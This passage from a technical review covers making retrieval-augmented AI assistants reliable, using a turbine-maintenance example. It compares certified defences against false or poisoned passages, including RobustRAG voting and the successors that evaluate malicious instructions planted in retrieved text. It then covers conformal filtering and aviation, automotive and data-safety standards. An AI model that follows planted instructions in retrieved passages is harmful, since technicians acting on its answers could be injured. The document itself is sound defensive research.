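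The guarantee is weaker against an attacker who edits existing passages than against one who inserts new ones. An inserted passage pushes out only the lowest-ranked passage, whereas an editor can choose which good passage to corrupt. With the keyword method, Mistral's certified accuracy on short-answer news questions was 38% against insertion and 28% against editing.

Certification also requires the reference answer and a set of passages known to be clean, so it can evaluate a system in advance but can't show that a live answer to a technician is protected. The simple vote allows a weaker check on live answers. If the vote is 8 to 2 and at most two passages have been altered, the unaltered passages would have produced the same answer, though that answer may still be false.

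On Mistral, RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Its ten separate calls take less than ten times as long because each one reads a single short passage.

### One right passage, or an answer spread over two

Xiang and colleagues note that no method can recover the right answer from the passages alone unless the useful passages outnumber the false ones. This condition is often realistic for web search, where many pages repeat a well-known fact, but a set of controlled manuals normally states each waiting time only once. If the search returns revision 4, revision 3 and three K3 procedures, the correct waiting time can at best tie with the outdated one, and only if the model declines to answer from all three K3 passages. If six sites uploaded their own copies of revision 3 and never deleted them, the outdated time wins because it appears in more passages.

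Voting also works poorly when the answer depends on combining several passages. Suppose a technician asks how long to wait at turbine 17. One passage lists turbine 17 as having a type B converter, and another gives 15 minutes for type B. A model that reads each passage separately can't answer from either one, so there are no answers to count, even though all the evidence was retrieved.

RobustRAG can put neighbouring passages into groups and answer from each group. With groups of three, its decoding method recovered the 7 points of accuracy it had lost on recent news when used with Mistral. But ten passages then make only four groups, so a single false passage corrupts a quarter of the votes, and the certified accuracy falls. Grouping also helps with the turbine 17 example only if both passages about the turbine are in the same group.

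Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones. For example, to find how long to wait for turbine 17, the system would first ask which converter the turbine has, then how long to wait for that type. The second answer depends on the first, so the guarantee would have to hold for both.

Results from other researchers are mixed. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran RobustRAG's keyword method on HotpotQA's multi-passage questions. With no attack, the small model Vicuna 7B scored 44% with the keyword method and 55% with ordinary RAG, while Mistral scored 57% and 55%. Mistral may have answered some of the questions from a single passage or from memory, which it could not do for turbine 17.

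No voting scheme can make up for a failed search. *With Argus Eyes* (2026), a study of documents that retrievers fail to reach, notes that defences like RobustRAG act only on passages already retrieved.

### Successors to RobustRAG

Later methods select passages instead of taking a vote. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage separately, but uses those answers only to find which passages contradict each other. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining passages together. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage shifts the internal state of a second model and discards the outliers. Tan and colleagues compare the vectors of small subsets of passages.

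| Method | What it keeps | Main assumptions | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | The largest set of passages without a contradiction | At most a fifth of the passages are false, and the contradiction detector rarely errs | The kept set very probably contains no false passage |
| Quan and colleagues | The passages closest to the majority | Fewer than half are false, and false ones lie apart from true ones | The kept set contains no false passage |
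| Tan and colleagues | An average of the most central subset | More than half of all subsets contain no false passage | A limit on how far false passages can move that average |

ReliabilityRAG avoids much of RobustRAG's loss of quality. With GPT-4o-mini and intact documents, it scored 80.1 on biographies, against 61.2 for RobustRAG and 81.0 for ordinary RAG. With malicious instructions planted in the top-ranked passage, it scored 77.9 and RobustRAG 60.4. The scores under attack were measured for only one kind of attack and aren't guaranteed.

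The proof by Shen and colleagues requires a detector that rarely finds contradictions between honest answers. With ten passages, two of them false, it must find one in fewer than one in 16 pairs of honest answers. With 50 passages, ten of them false, the limit is one in 80. Their detector is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one. Those tests use other kinds of sentences, so the error rate on short answers may be lower, but a developer would have to measure it before relying on the proof.

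Quan and colleagues assume that false passages look different to the second model, but they acknowledge that not every false document will. Revision 3 probably won't, because it shares nearly all its wording with revision 4.

By default, PRA-RAG's proof allows only one false passage among eight. The method forms all 56 subsets of three passages, and the proof requires a majority of them to be clean. One false passage leaves 35 clean subsets, but two leave only 20. The proof also limits only how far a vector can shift, and doesn't guarantee the answer itself. In one test with Mistral, this limit averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which is loose given that vectors 90 degrees apart have a similarity of zero. The measured results are better than the limit implies, with the attacker's answer appearing in at most 9% of cases. Tan and colleagues also report that PRA-RAG takes about 6 seconds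 per question, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG.

All of these methods favour the answer that most retrieved passages support. In the week after the manufacturer issues revision 4, several older copies may contradict the new manual, and a method that removes outliers would then remove the only correct waiting time. ReliabilityRAG can also use other signals of reliability, such as search rank. Rank wouldn't distinguish the two revisions, but their status in a register would. Yang and colleagues list this kind of robust aggregation among the defences not yet tested on their corrupted documents.

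### A threshold from 200 past cases

Developers often guess the cut-off for a filter that drops low-scoring passages, but conformal prediction can set it from data. Suppose the turbine assistant's developer wants to lose no more than about 5% of relevant passages in future. The developer collects 200 passages that people have marked as relevant to some question and records the filter's relevance score for each.

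Now a new relevant passage arrives. If it comes from the same source as the other 200, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 201. It falls below the tenth-lowest calibration score only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, so the filter removes it with a probability of

$$\frac{10}{201}\approx 4.98\%$$

A cut-off at the tenth-lowest score therefore keeps the new passage with about 95% probability. In general, for *n* calibration cases and an accepted miss rate α, the cut-off is the score ranked ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the highest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With *n* = 200 and α = 0.05, 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, so the cut-off is the 191st score from the top, or the tenth from the bottom.

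The derivation holds even if the relevance score is poor, but a poor score sets the cut-off so low that the filter removes almost nothing. The derivation also requires enough cases, at least 999 for a miss rate of 0.1%.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 200 that the developer might have collected. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between about 92% and 98%.

### The filter in practice

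Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, tested such a filter on two document collections, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME. They cut the retrieved documents into 500-character snippets and scored each one, either by the similarity of its vector to the question's or by asking GPT-4o to rate its relevance. They used Llama 3.3 70B to label which snippets counted as relevant, and people reviewed a tenth of the labels.

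Coverage, the share of relevant snippets that the filter keeps, met or slightly exceeded the target at every setting from 60% to 95%. The NeuCLIR results also include the amount of context the filter removed and the F1 score of the answers, which measures how well they match a list of facts compiled by people. F1 was 0.69 without a filter.

| Target coverage | Vector similarity: context removed | F1 | GPT-4o rating: context removed | F1 |
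|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22.2% | 0.72 | 46.5% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% | 0.68 |

In this table, the context shrinks by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, somewhat less than the factor of two to three given in the paper's abstract. Chakraborty and colleagues found the F1 gains at the 90% and 95% targets statistically significant, but the gains are small, and the last two columns are a reason for caution. The GPT-4o filter removed almost the same amount of context at targets of 90% and 80%, yet F1 differed by 0.02, about as much as the gains. It is safer to conclude that the filter removed a third to a half of the context without clearly harming the answers.

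The same Llama model labeled the snippets for relevance and wrote the answers. The guarantee therefore covers only the snippets that this model labeled relevant. If the model did not label a warning as relevant, the guarantee does not require the filter to keep it.

In the paper, a fixed similarity cut-off of 0.50 removed 35% of the context and kept 76% of the relevant snippets, with large differences between questions. The conformal filter with vector scores also applies a single similarity cut-off to all questions, and it removed the same 35% when the target was to keep 90% of relevant snippets. The paper does not explain why coverage differs so much. One possible reason is that the 76% is an average over questions and the conformal figure is an average over snippets. If so, the filter keeps a smaller share of the relevant snippets for questions that have few of them, and the average over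 snippets hides this.

The guarantee allows a filter to lose a larger share of relevant passages on some topics than on others. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 relevant passages concern isolation. A filter that removes 25 of those and 25 of the other 950 meets its target of losing at most 5%, but loses half the isolation passages. Calibrating isolation questions separately, with their own labelled cases, remedies this. Procedures that span several passages also need stricter targets. If an answer depends on three passages and the filter may lose each with a probability of 5%, the guaranteed probability of keeping all three is only 85%.

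### A bound on average risk

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, apply related statistics to the generated text instead of the passages. The developer runs one configuration of the system on *N* calibration questions and gives each result a risk between 0 and 1. If the average risk is *R̂*, then with confidence 1 − δ the average on future questions from the same source is no higher than the largest *b* that satisfies

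$$\hat R\,\ln\frac{\hat R}{b}+(1-\hat R)\,\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-b}\;\le\;\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

With 1,000 questions, an average risk of 0.10 and 95% confidence, *b* is about 0.125. Kang and colleagues also compute a second bound from the binomial distribution and use the smaller of the two, which is about 0.12 here. If no calibration question fails, the formula above gives the earlier rule that a 1% limit requires 299 tests.

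Developers usually try several configurations, for example with different numbers of passages, and pick the one with the best score, which is partly luck. C-RAG corrects for this by dividing the permitted error among the configurations. If the total is 5% and there are 20 configurations, each must pass a test at 0.25%.

How useful the bound is depends on how risk is defined. In the paper's typical example, the system writes several answers to each question, and the risk is 1 minus the word overlap between the reference and the best answer. Writing more answers can lower this risk without improving any of them, and a technician sees only one. Word overlap also changes little when a number is wrong. A 20-word instruction with "5" in place of "15" matches the reference in 19 words and has a risk of 0.05. But the bound holds for any risk between 0 and 1, so the developer can have the system write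 one answer per question and set the risk to 1 whenever the waiting time is wrong.

### When future cases differ from past ones

Both the conformal filter and C-RAG's basic bound assume that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. This is the main objection to such guarantees, because a maintenance corpus changes all the time. A manual for a new turbine type may use different terms and get lower scores. A mobile app may lead technicians to type three words instead of a sentence. After such a change, the old cut-off no longer has a guarantee, and the filter's output doesn't show that anything has changed.

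Chakraborty and colleagues used different topics for their calibration and test questions, and the filter met its targets on the new topics. However, both sets of topics came from the same collections and the same kind of task.

One reply is to allow for a limited amount of change. Kang and colleagues extend C-RAG's bound to future questions that differ from the calibration questions by no more than a stated amount. A simple case shows the price. Suppose 10% of the relevant passages will come from a new manual about which nothing is known, and the filter misses 5% of the others. In the worst case it removes every passage from the new manual, so the guaranteed miss rate becomes

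$$0.9\times 5\%+10\%=14.5\%$$

The old cases can't show how large the change will be, so the developer has to justify the 10% in some other way, for instance from the number of new turbines in service.

The other response is to recalibrate with newly labelled cases, which restores the guarantee for as long as the new conditions last. Chakraborty and colleagues leave an automatic version to future work. For a new manual, a 95% target needs at least 19 labelled relevant passages, with the cut-off set at their lowest score, but with so few the true rate could be as low as 82%. The guarantee doesn't apply until those passages are labelled, and technicians are most likely to ask about a new manual in the days after it arrives.

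RobustRAG's proof for a single question covers any text the false passage could contain, so it doesn't depend on exchangeability. But a developer who expects the same certified accuracy on next month's questions is relying on exchangeability, because they assume that those questions will resemble the test questions.

### Keeping a passage and telling the truth

Even if exchangeability holds perfectly, the conformal filter's guarantee doesn't ensure a correct answer, because it doesn't cover passages the retriever missed, and the model can still misread a passage the filter kept.

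A relevant passage can still be false. People labelling passages would probably mark revision 3 as relevant, so the filter could meet its target exactly even if every manual in the corpus were out of date.

The developer could tell the labellers to count a passage as relevant only if its revision is valid. The filter would then keep about 95% of the valid passages, but revision 3 would get the same high scores as before and stay in the prompt. The guarantee limits only how many good passages the filter removes, so the filter can still let through any number of bad ones.

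## How established safety standards treat abnormal inputs and bad data

Established safety standards in aviation and the car industry require developers to decide beforehand what a system will do when its inputs are missing, late or wrong, and then show that it does so. For example, a flight computer can lose a sensor, a message between two parts of a car can arrive late, and a navigation database can contain a runway that has since closed. The standards require more evidence when a failure could cause more harm.

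Three of the main standards cover software: DO-178C for aircraft, IEC 61508 for electronic safety functions across industry, and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. DO-200B covers aeronautical databases, and *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from a professional network, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), covers data in any safety-related system.

| Document and edition | Scale of rigour | What it asks for when inputs are bad |
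|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (2011) | Levels E to A, with A the strictest | A correct response to abnormal inputs, confirmed by tests |
| IEC 61508-3 (2010) | Safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4 | Techniques for detecting faults and keeping vital functions running |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D | Error handling, tests with injected faults, warnings and reduced operation |
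| DO-200B (2015) | Assurance levels for data | Control of data quality from supplier to user |
| Data Safety Guidance 4.0 (2026) | Data safety assurance levels | Evidence that data have the properties safety depends on, or defences against data that lack them |

A maintenance assistant is outside the scope of most of these documents, so its developer would be following them by choice.

### Aircraft software and the specified response

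RTCA, a US standards organisation, published DO-178C in December 2011. The standard separates normal-range test cases (section 6.4.2.1), which use valid inputs, from robustness test cases (section 6.4.2.2), which use abnormal ones. Suppose a converter's control software reads the coolant temperature every 100 milliseconds, and valid readings run from −40 to 120 °C (all turbine figures in this section are illustrative). Normal-range tests would use −40, 20 and 120, while robustness tests would use −41, 121, a missing reading and a late one. A few tests are enough because the software should treat every reading above 120 the same way.

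A test case must also include the expected result, according to a definition quoted in a discussion paper by EUROCAE, the European body that publishes the same standard as ED-12C. Writing the test for 121 °C therefore requires deciding whether the software should use the last valid reading, reduce power or shut down. According to a note added in DO-178C and reproduced in the *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, robustness testing can't be complete if the requirements don't specify the right response to abnormal inputs. If a test exposes a gap, the developer corrects the requirements. Once the requirements cover every abnormal condition, the robustness tests follow from them.

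A RAG system's reply to a damaged passage is easier to judge if a written requirement defines acceptable behaviour before the test. Suppose the assistant receives the K4 isolation procedure without its waiting time and replies that the manual gives no figure but 15 minutes is typical. Without a written requirement, one reviewer might call that helpful and another might call it dangerous. If the requirement forbids isolation steps unless a valid K4 passage gives the waiting time, the reply fails the test.

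Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA, reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C as an assurance case. It shows how the demands grow with the severity of the worst fault:

| Level | Worst effect of a software fault | Robustness measured against | Evidence added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | High-level requirements | Tests, traceability and configuration records |
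| C | Major | High- and low-level requirements | Checks of the source code, and tests that execute every statement |
| B | Hazardous | The same | Tests of every decision outcome, and independent checks of many items |
| A | Catastrophic | The same | More independent checks, and the strictest test coverage |

High-level requirements define what the software does, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. Level E software has no effect on safety and no objectives to meet. Even Level D software must respond correctly to abnormal inputs, so much of the difference between levels is how thoroughly the developer must prove that the software does so. Holloway and Graydon found that levels B and A differ only in confidence in the evidence.

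They also point out that DO-178C is designed to ensure that software meets its requirements. Meeting them makes the software safe only if a separate safety process has produced the right requirements. If the assistant were required to quote the waiting time from the highest-ranked passage, a version that repeated the 5 minutes from revision 3 would pass.

### Detecting faults and falling back

IEC 61508 applies to safety functions such as the one described in a 2024 talk from the Norwegian university NTNU. Sensors measure the pressure in a vessel, a controller evaluates the readings, and a valve shuts off the flow if necessary. A hazard and risk analysis determines the safety integrity level (SIL) that the function must meet.

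Part 3 of the standard, which covers software, lists techniques and how strongly it recommends each one at each SIL. It recommends both fault detection and graceful degradation more strongly at higher levels. Fault detection includes range checks and comparisons between sensors. Graceful degradation means giving up less important functions to keep the vital ones. If the pressure readings stop, for example, the controller can give up regulating the process and still close the valve.

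The list also includes artificial intelligence. Analog Devices' blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* summarises the 2010 edition as neutral on AI at SIL 1 and against it at every higher level. The standard's entry is narrower and covers only AI used to correct faults. Its rating of "not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because a developer can depart from it with reasons that an assessor accepts. The entry predates modern language models, but it is relevant to how they often handle missing data. An assistant that fills in a missing waiting time from the model's memory is using AI to correct an input fault, when it should report the fault.

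ISO 26262 bases the ASIL on how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver can control it. The last factor would count heavily for the technician, who can't see whether a capacitor is charged. According to Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), developers choose error-handling mechanisms when they design the software architecture, which clause 7 of part 6 covers. AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers, uses the terms fault detection, isolation and recovery in its *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level* (2024). For example, software might detect that one wheel-speed sensor's reading differs from the other three, ignore that sensor, and calculate the speed from the rest.

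In a fault injection test, engineers corrupt a signal or a stored value to check whether the error handling reacts. A warning and degradation strategy specifies how the car alerts the driver and which functions the car can still perform. For example, if dirt blocks the radar, cruise control might display a warning and stop regulating the distance to the car ahead.

The assistant could also fall back in steps. If the language model fails, the assistant could show the page from revision 4 without any generated text. If the register of valid revisions is unavailable, it could give a phone number and no procedure. In both cases the screen should show the technician what is missing.

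The developer could test this by disconnecting the search, deleting the waiting time from a passage, and marking revision 3 as current in the register. A well-designed assistant would react to the first two faults, but it cannot react to the false register entry if revision 3 is the only manual it retrieves, because everything it receives looks normal.

### Why a false document is unlike an invalid signal

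The temperature reading and the isolation procedure can fail in similar ways, but the faults are not equally easy to recognise.

| Fault | Temperature reading | Isolation procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No message within 100 milliseconds | No passage gives a waiting time |
| Out of range | 400 °C | "Wait 1,500 minutes" |
| Too old | The timestamp is two seconds old | The manufacturer has withdrawn the revision, but its text doesn't show this |
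| Plausible but wrong | A second sensor gives a different value | "Wait 5 minutes" |

The software can recognise the first two faults from what it receives. It can recognise an old sensor reading because readings expire at a known rate. Manuals have no such rate, since one revision may stay valid for ten years and the next for three weeks.

Like a citation checker, a check that uses only the text cannot detect that revision 3 has been withdrawn, because withdrawal does not change the text. The software also needs a record of the withdrawal.

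Signals can also be wrong and still look valid. SCSC describes a high-speed data bus that connected several safety-critical systems. A failed transceiver filled it with random noise. The receivers checked each message with parity bits and a cyclic redundancy check, which is a short code calculated from the message's contents, but the designers had planned for only occasional errors. Several noise messages passed the checks every second, and the result was potentially lethal. SCSC doesn't give the size of the code, but a 16-bit code accepts random noise about once in 65,536 attempts. At an illustrative 200,000 messages a second, that is

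$$\frac{200{,}000}{2^{16}}\approx 3 \text{ false messages a second}$$

The number of errors that get through depends on both how much bad data arrives and how good the check is. A filter that works well on a tidy corpus may let many withdrawn passages through after someone uploads an old archive.

A stronger code of 32 bits would have cut the false messages from noise to about one every six hours. No stronger code would help with revision 3, because it is not corrupted. A checksum or digital signature would only confirm that it is exactly what the manufacturer issued.

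Sensor systems usually guard against wrong readings that look plausible by using redundancy. If two independent sensors are each wrong 1% of the time, both are wrong only 0.01% of the time. Two copies of revision 3 of the manual don't give this protection because they have the same origin. An independent check on the manual must come from another source, such as the manufacturer's register, a label on the cabinet or the technician's voltage tester. The voltage test is the most independent of the three, because the register and the label may share an error if the same office supplied both figures.

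### Rules for data

Aviation has rules for data that pass their format checks but may still be unfit for use. The FAA's *AC 20-153B*, a circular on DO-200B, lists seven characteristics of data quality: accuracy, resolution, assurance level (usually called "integrity"), timeliness, completeness, traceability and format. ICAO (2018), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines data quality as the degree of confidence that data meet the user's requirements for these characteristics, so the same data can be good enough for one user but not for another.

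Timeliness was added late to some of these lists. The FAA's *AC 20-153* (2005), which covers the earlier DO-200A, lists accuracy, resolution, integrity, traceability and format, but not timeliness. ICAO's *Data Quality Requirements in New Annex 15* notes that ICAO's own rules then included only accuracy, resolution and integrity, and proposes adding the missing characteristics. An unaltered copy of revision 3 meets the requirements for integrity, format and traceability, and checking its accuracy requires already knowing the correct waiting time. A timeliness requirement gives someone a reason to check for a newer revision.

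(The training company AFuzion refers to "DO-200B/C", so anyone who names the standard in a contract should check which revision is current.)

DO-200B covers data handling from the supplier interface through receipt and processing to distribution. Processing needs control because, according to the 2005 circular, converting data to their final format has created errors when the result no longer matched the assumptions built into the software that used it. Splitting manuals into passages is a conversion of this kind, so the assistant's developer should check the safety figures and their exceptions in the finished index, even if the manufacturer has already checked the manual.

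SCSC's guidance goes further and lists 24 properties that data may need. These are some that matter for the technician's question:

| Property | Meaning | For the isolation procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Correct, true and unaltered | The 15-minute wait is right for the K4 |
| Completeness | Nothing missing or lost | The exception for a failed discharge circuit stays with the step |
| Timeliness | As up to date as required | Revision 4 is in the index before crews need it |
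| Traceability | Linked to its source | The answer shows the revision and page |
| Suppression | Never to be used again | Revision 3 can't reach a prompt |
| Lifetime | A known expiry | Someone reviews each manual by a set date |
| "Goldilocks" | Neither too much nor too little | The prompt holds the procedure and its warnings, without ten similar ones |

Analysts ask what would happen if the data lost each property. The answer depends on how the data is used. An accident investigator may need revision 3, so it stays in the archive and is suppressed only in prompts for technicians.

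Under the guidance, developers can satisfy a data safety requirement either by showing that the data have the necessary properties before the system uses them, or by building a system that remains safe when the data lack those properties. The assistant can handle a missing waiting time safely by declining to answer, but to guard against an outdated one, somebody has to establish whether the manual is current before the assistant uses it.

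Correct data can also become dangerous because of how a system uses them. SCSC gives the example of an electronic sea chart that hides small features when the navigator zooms out, although the navigator still needs to know about them. Similarly, the assistant leaves revision 4 out of the prompt if it ranks sixth and only five passages fit.

A data safety assurance level sets how rigorously the developer must demonstrate these properties. Waiting times could have a high level and paint codes a low one in the same manual. The guidance also requires developers to consider missing, hidden and malicious data and to reassess the system after changes. These requirements are conditions for claiming conformity with the guidance, not legal duties. Sector standards take precedence where they set their own data objectives.

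SCSC also describes a gap that a facilitator noticed in a 2020 hazard study. The team had considered how the system would detect and reject bad data, but not what would happen if it kept rejecting data for a long time. The assistant's fallback has the same gap. If the link to the revision register fails on a Friday, the assistant declines every isolation question. That is safe for an hour, while technicians can phone an engineer. By Monday the engineer may have stopped answering, and the crews may be working from an old binder that contains revision 3. The requirement should therefore include a time limit, after which somebody has to restore the link or distribute the current pages another way.

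### Requirements that carry over

A developer can write the specified responses for the assistant in the form that DO-178C requires for aircraft software.

| Abnormal condition | What reveals it | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| The search takes more than five seconds | A timer | Open the controlled manual instead of answering |
| A passage has no turbine type | A missing label | Discard the passage and log the fault |
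| The manufacturer has withdrawn the revision | The register | Discard the passage and search valid revisions only |
| Two valid passages give different waiting times | A comparison of the figures | Give no procedure and refer the technician to an engineer |
| The register is out of date | Nothing in the software | The technician tests for voltage before touching a conductor |

Each row except the last gives testers an input and an expected result. The last row assigns the remaining risk to a person, so the assurance case must show that crews do the test.

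DO-178C also has rules for parameter data items, data files that change how software behaves without changing its code. According to the FAA, the requirements should specify how the software uses such a file, its structure, the attributes of each element and, where applicable, the element's value. Even at Level D, the developer has to show that the file is correct and complete. Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction adds an independent check from Level B upward.

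A whole corpus of manuals is too large and varied for this treatment, but the figures that are most dangerous to get wrong may not be. Suppose the manuals contain 30 isolation procedures with four safety figures each. Two people can check all 120 figures against the current manuals and put them in a table with the turbine type, the revision and any exceptions. Ordinary software then looks up and displays the waiting time, and the language model writes only the surrounding explanation. Tests can cover every entry, and a range check makes sense again. The developer still has to keep the table current, but updating 120 figures is much easier than controlling every sentence the model might retrieve.

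Load control is also useful. Holloway and Graydon explain that it ensures that only authorised versions of the software and its parameter data reach an aircraft, and that people know which versions are in which aircraft. Turbine crews often work without a phone signal, so their tablets may store a copy of the index. Replacing revision 3 on the server does not update a tablet that last connected in April. The developer needs a record of the index version on every tablet and a rule that stops the system from using an expired copy to answer isolation questions.

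### Where the methods stop working

The temperature tests relied on sorting every possible reading into a few classes, such as valid, too high, too low and missing. A 12-bit sensor has only 4,096 possible values, whereas a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words. Most of these are nonsense, but the rest don't fall into classes that a single test can represent. A model may handle one K3 procedure correctly and fail on another that differs by a sentence. Degradation tests therefore only sample the possible texts, while robustness tests can come close to covering a sensor's possible inputs.

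Repeatability is also a problem. A conventional program with the same inputs and starting conditions should produce the same result every time, but a language model often picks its words partly at random. Testers can allow for different wording by checking only that the answer gives 15 minutes and cites revision 4, but this doesn't help if the figure itself varies. If the model gives the wrong wait in 2% of runs with the same prompt, testers need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Turning off the random choice reduces the variation, but the answer can still change when the question is worded differently.

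From Level C upwards, the standard requires statement coverage, which is useful for conventional software because untested statements may hide faults. It is less informative for a language model, which runs nearly the same code for every question and stores what it has learned in billions of numbers. One question about paint can execute almost every statement in the program and reveal nothing about how the model handles isolation procedures. Level C also requires low-level requirements from which programmers write the source code, and no such requirements exist for the numbers that training produces. A developer could at least attempt to meet the objectives of Level D, which doesn't require low-level requirements. But Level D is meant for software whose failure has minor effects, so a system that can lead somebody to open a live cabinet would probably not qualify.

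### The case for using these standards, and the case against

DO-178C is more flexible than its reputation suggests. Holloway and Graydon found that its objectives are binding but that developers may propose other activities for meeting them, if the regulator approves. The requirement to respond correctly to abnormal inputs makes as much sense for the assistant as for an autopilot, even if the evidence has to be statistical. The data standards need even less adaptation, because a withdrawn manual is a data problem whether a person or a language model reads it.

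When a developer can't meet an objective and wants to replace it, nobody can show that the substitute gives the same protection without knowing the reason for the objective. Holloway and Graydon often found no stated reason why a set of objectives was sufficient. They report that the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but agreed little on why. For example, thousands of varied questions might partly replace statement coverage if its purpose is to find untested behaviour, but not if its purpose is to find code that serves no requirement.

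A supplier could truthfully claim that its document filter meets a SIL or a DO-178C level, and a customer could wrongly assume that the claim also covers the assistant's answers. The FAA has long approved software only for specific products. Holloway and Graydon suggest that this practice may be wise, because without project details they couldn't judge whether the supporting arguments were adequate. A certificate for the filter would likewise be weak evidence about the whole assistant.

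These objections apply much more strongly to the language model than to the software around it. The register lookup, the table of waiting times and the timer are conventional programs, and the established standards suit them well. DO-178C also allows for safety monitoring (section 2.4.3), in which one component watches another and steps in when it fails. A monitor could compare the waiting time in the assistant's draft with the checked table and block the answer if they differ or if it can't find a figure. That would stop the 5-minute answer even if revision 3 reached the prompt.

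The monitor protects only against errors listed in the table. It would not detect that the model had left out the instruction to lock the breaker unless the developer had added a check for that step. For unlisted errors, the developer needs methods that deal with the limits of the model's performance, which ISO 21448 and the newer standards for machine learning attempt to provide.

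## How newer standards and laws treat performance limits in machine learning

When the assistant in the illustrative turbine example repeats the 5-minute wait from revision 3, the search, the model and the display may all have worked as designed. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 deal mainly with faults, so car makers needed another standard for harm that occurs without a fault. For example, the camera in an emergency-braking system can miss a pedestrian against a low sun even when every component works. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), often called SOTIF, covers cases like this.

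### Harm from a system that works as designed

The standard defines its goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency of specification means the developers did not specify the right behaviour. A performance insufficiency means the system, as built, doesn't perform well enough in some situations. The turbine assistant could have both. A requirement to "answer from the manuals" that doesn't mention revisions is an insufficiency of specification, and a model that relies on whatever the retriever supplies has a performance insufficiency.

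An insufficiency causes harm only when a condition triggers it. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, describes triggering conditions as the specific conditions in a driving scenario that start a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event.

| Term | Emergency braking | Turbine assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The camera can't pick out a person against strong light | The model trusts the passages in its prompt |
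| Triggering condition | The sun is low behind a pedestrian | Revision 3 is the only revision retrieved |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car doesn't brake | The assistant gives the 5-minute wait |
| Harm | The car hits the pedestrian | The technician touches a charged capacitor |

The comparison with a camera's weakness in bright light is imperfect because that weakness has no benefit, whereas a model's reliance on its documents makes retrieval useful. Wu and colleagues found that making GPT-4o less likely to accept retrieved documents also made it reject more correct ones. For a private manual, the developer will usually gain more by keeping revision 3 out of the prompt than by making the model less reliant on its documents.

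A second camera of the same type doesn't help either. The software vendor itemis points out that it has the same weakness as the first.

### Known and unknown hazards

SOTIF analysis sorts scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether they are hazardous. For the assistant, the four areas might contain these cases:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The retriever returns revision 4 alone | The retriever returns revision 3 alone |
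| Unknown | An untested wording that still gets the right answer | A scanning error that puts a K3 waiting time under a K4 heading |

(The scanning error is "unknown" only until someone finds it.)

According to itemis, developers reduce the known hazards by improving the system's functions, sharpening its specifications or restricting its use. The assistant's developer could filter passages against the register of valid revisions, require every waiting time to come from a valid revision, or block isolation questions until the register is connected. The contents of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* also list handing over authority and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The assistant would hand over authority by referring the technician to an engineer. Foreseeable misuse would include a technician using an answer for a K4 on the K3 next to it.

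Unknown hazards are harder to deal with because nobody can write a test for a condition they haven't thought of. ISO (2021) labelled them "Area 3" in a draft of the standard. According to ASAM, the aim is to make the chance of meeting one sufficiently low. itemis lists scenario analysis, simulation and validation in real operation as ways to search for them.

Statistics offers a rough measure of how much remains to be found. Suppose reviewers examine *N* logged questions, together with the passages retrieved for each, and sort the problems they find into types of triggering condition. If *n*₁ of those types occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next question meets a type not yet seen is

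$$\hat P(\text{new condition})=\frac{n_1}{N}$$

If 2,000 questions included 12 types of condition, and five of those types appeared only once, the estimated share of questions involving a type not yet seen would be 5/2,000, or 0.25%. The estimate uses the types seen once because, when there are many of them, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. Not every question involving an unseen type would get a wrong answer.

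The estimate misses any condition that reviewers can't recognise, so they need the register beside them to notice revision 3. It is also valid only if future questions and documents resemble past ones. Adee's thesis on automated driving describes vehicles as working in an "open context", an intricate environment that changes continually. A maintenance corpus is similar, since every new revision makes the previous one a possible triggering condition. The standard accordingly has a clause on the operation phase, which, according to the contents published by ISO (2022), includes topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving problems.

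ISO 21448 is for road vehicles, but a turbine company could borrow its method, which doesn't depend on the vehicle. The method lets developers name an error and include it in their analysis when they would miss it if they looked only for broken parts.

### Documents written for machine learning

ISO 21448 doesn't deal specifically with components that learn from data, but several newer documents do. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), applies to AI in cars. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), covers AI and safety functions across industries, and a three-part specification, TS 22440, is due to succeed it. For aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) has summarised its proposals in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) describe a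 joint standard in preparation (SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324).

| Document | Latest dated status | Force |
|---|---|---|
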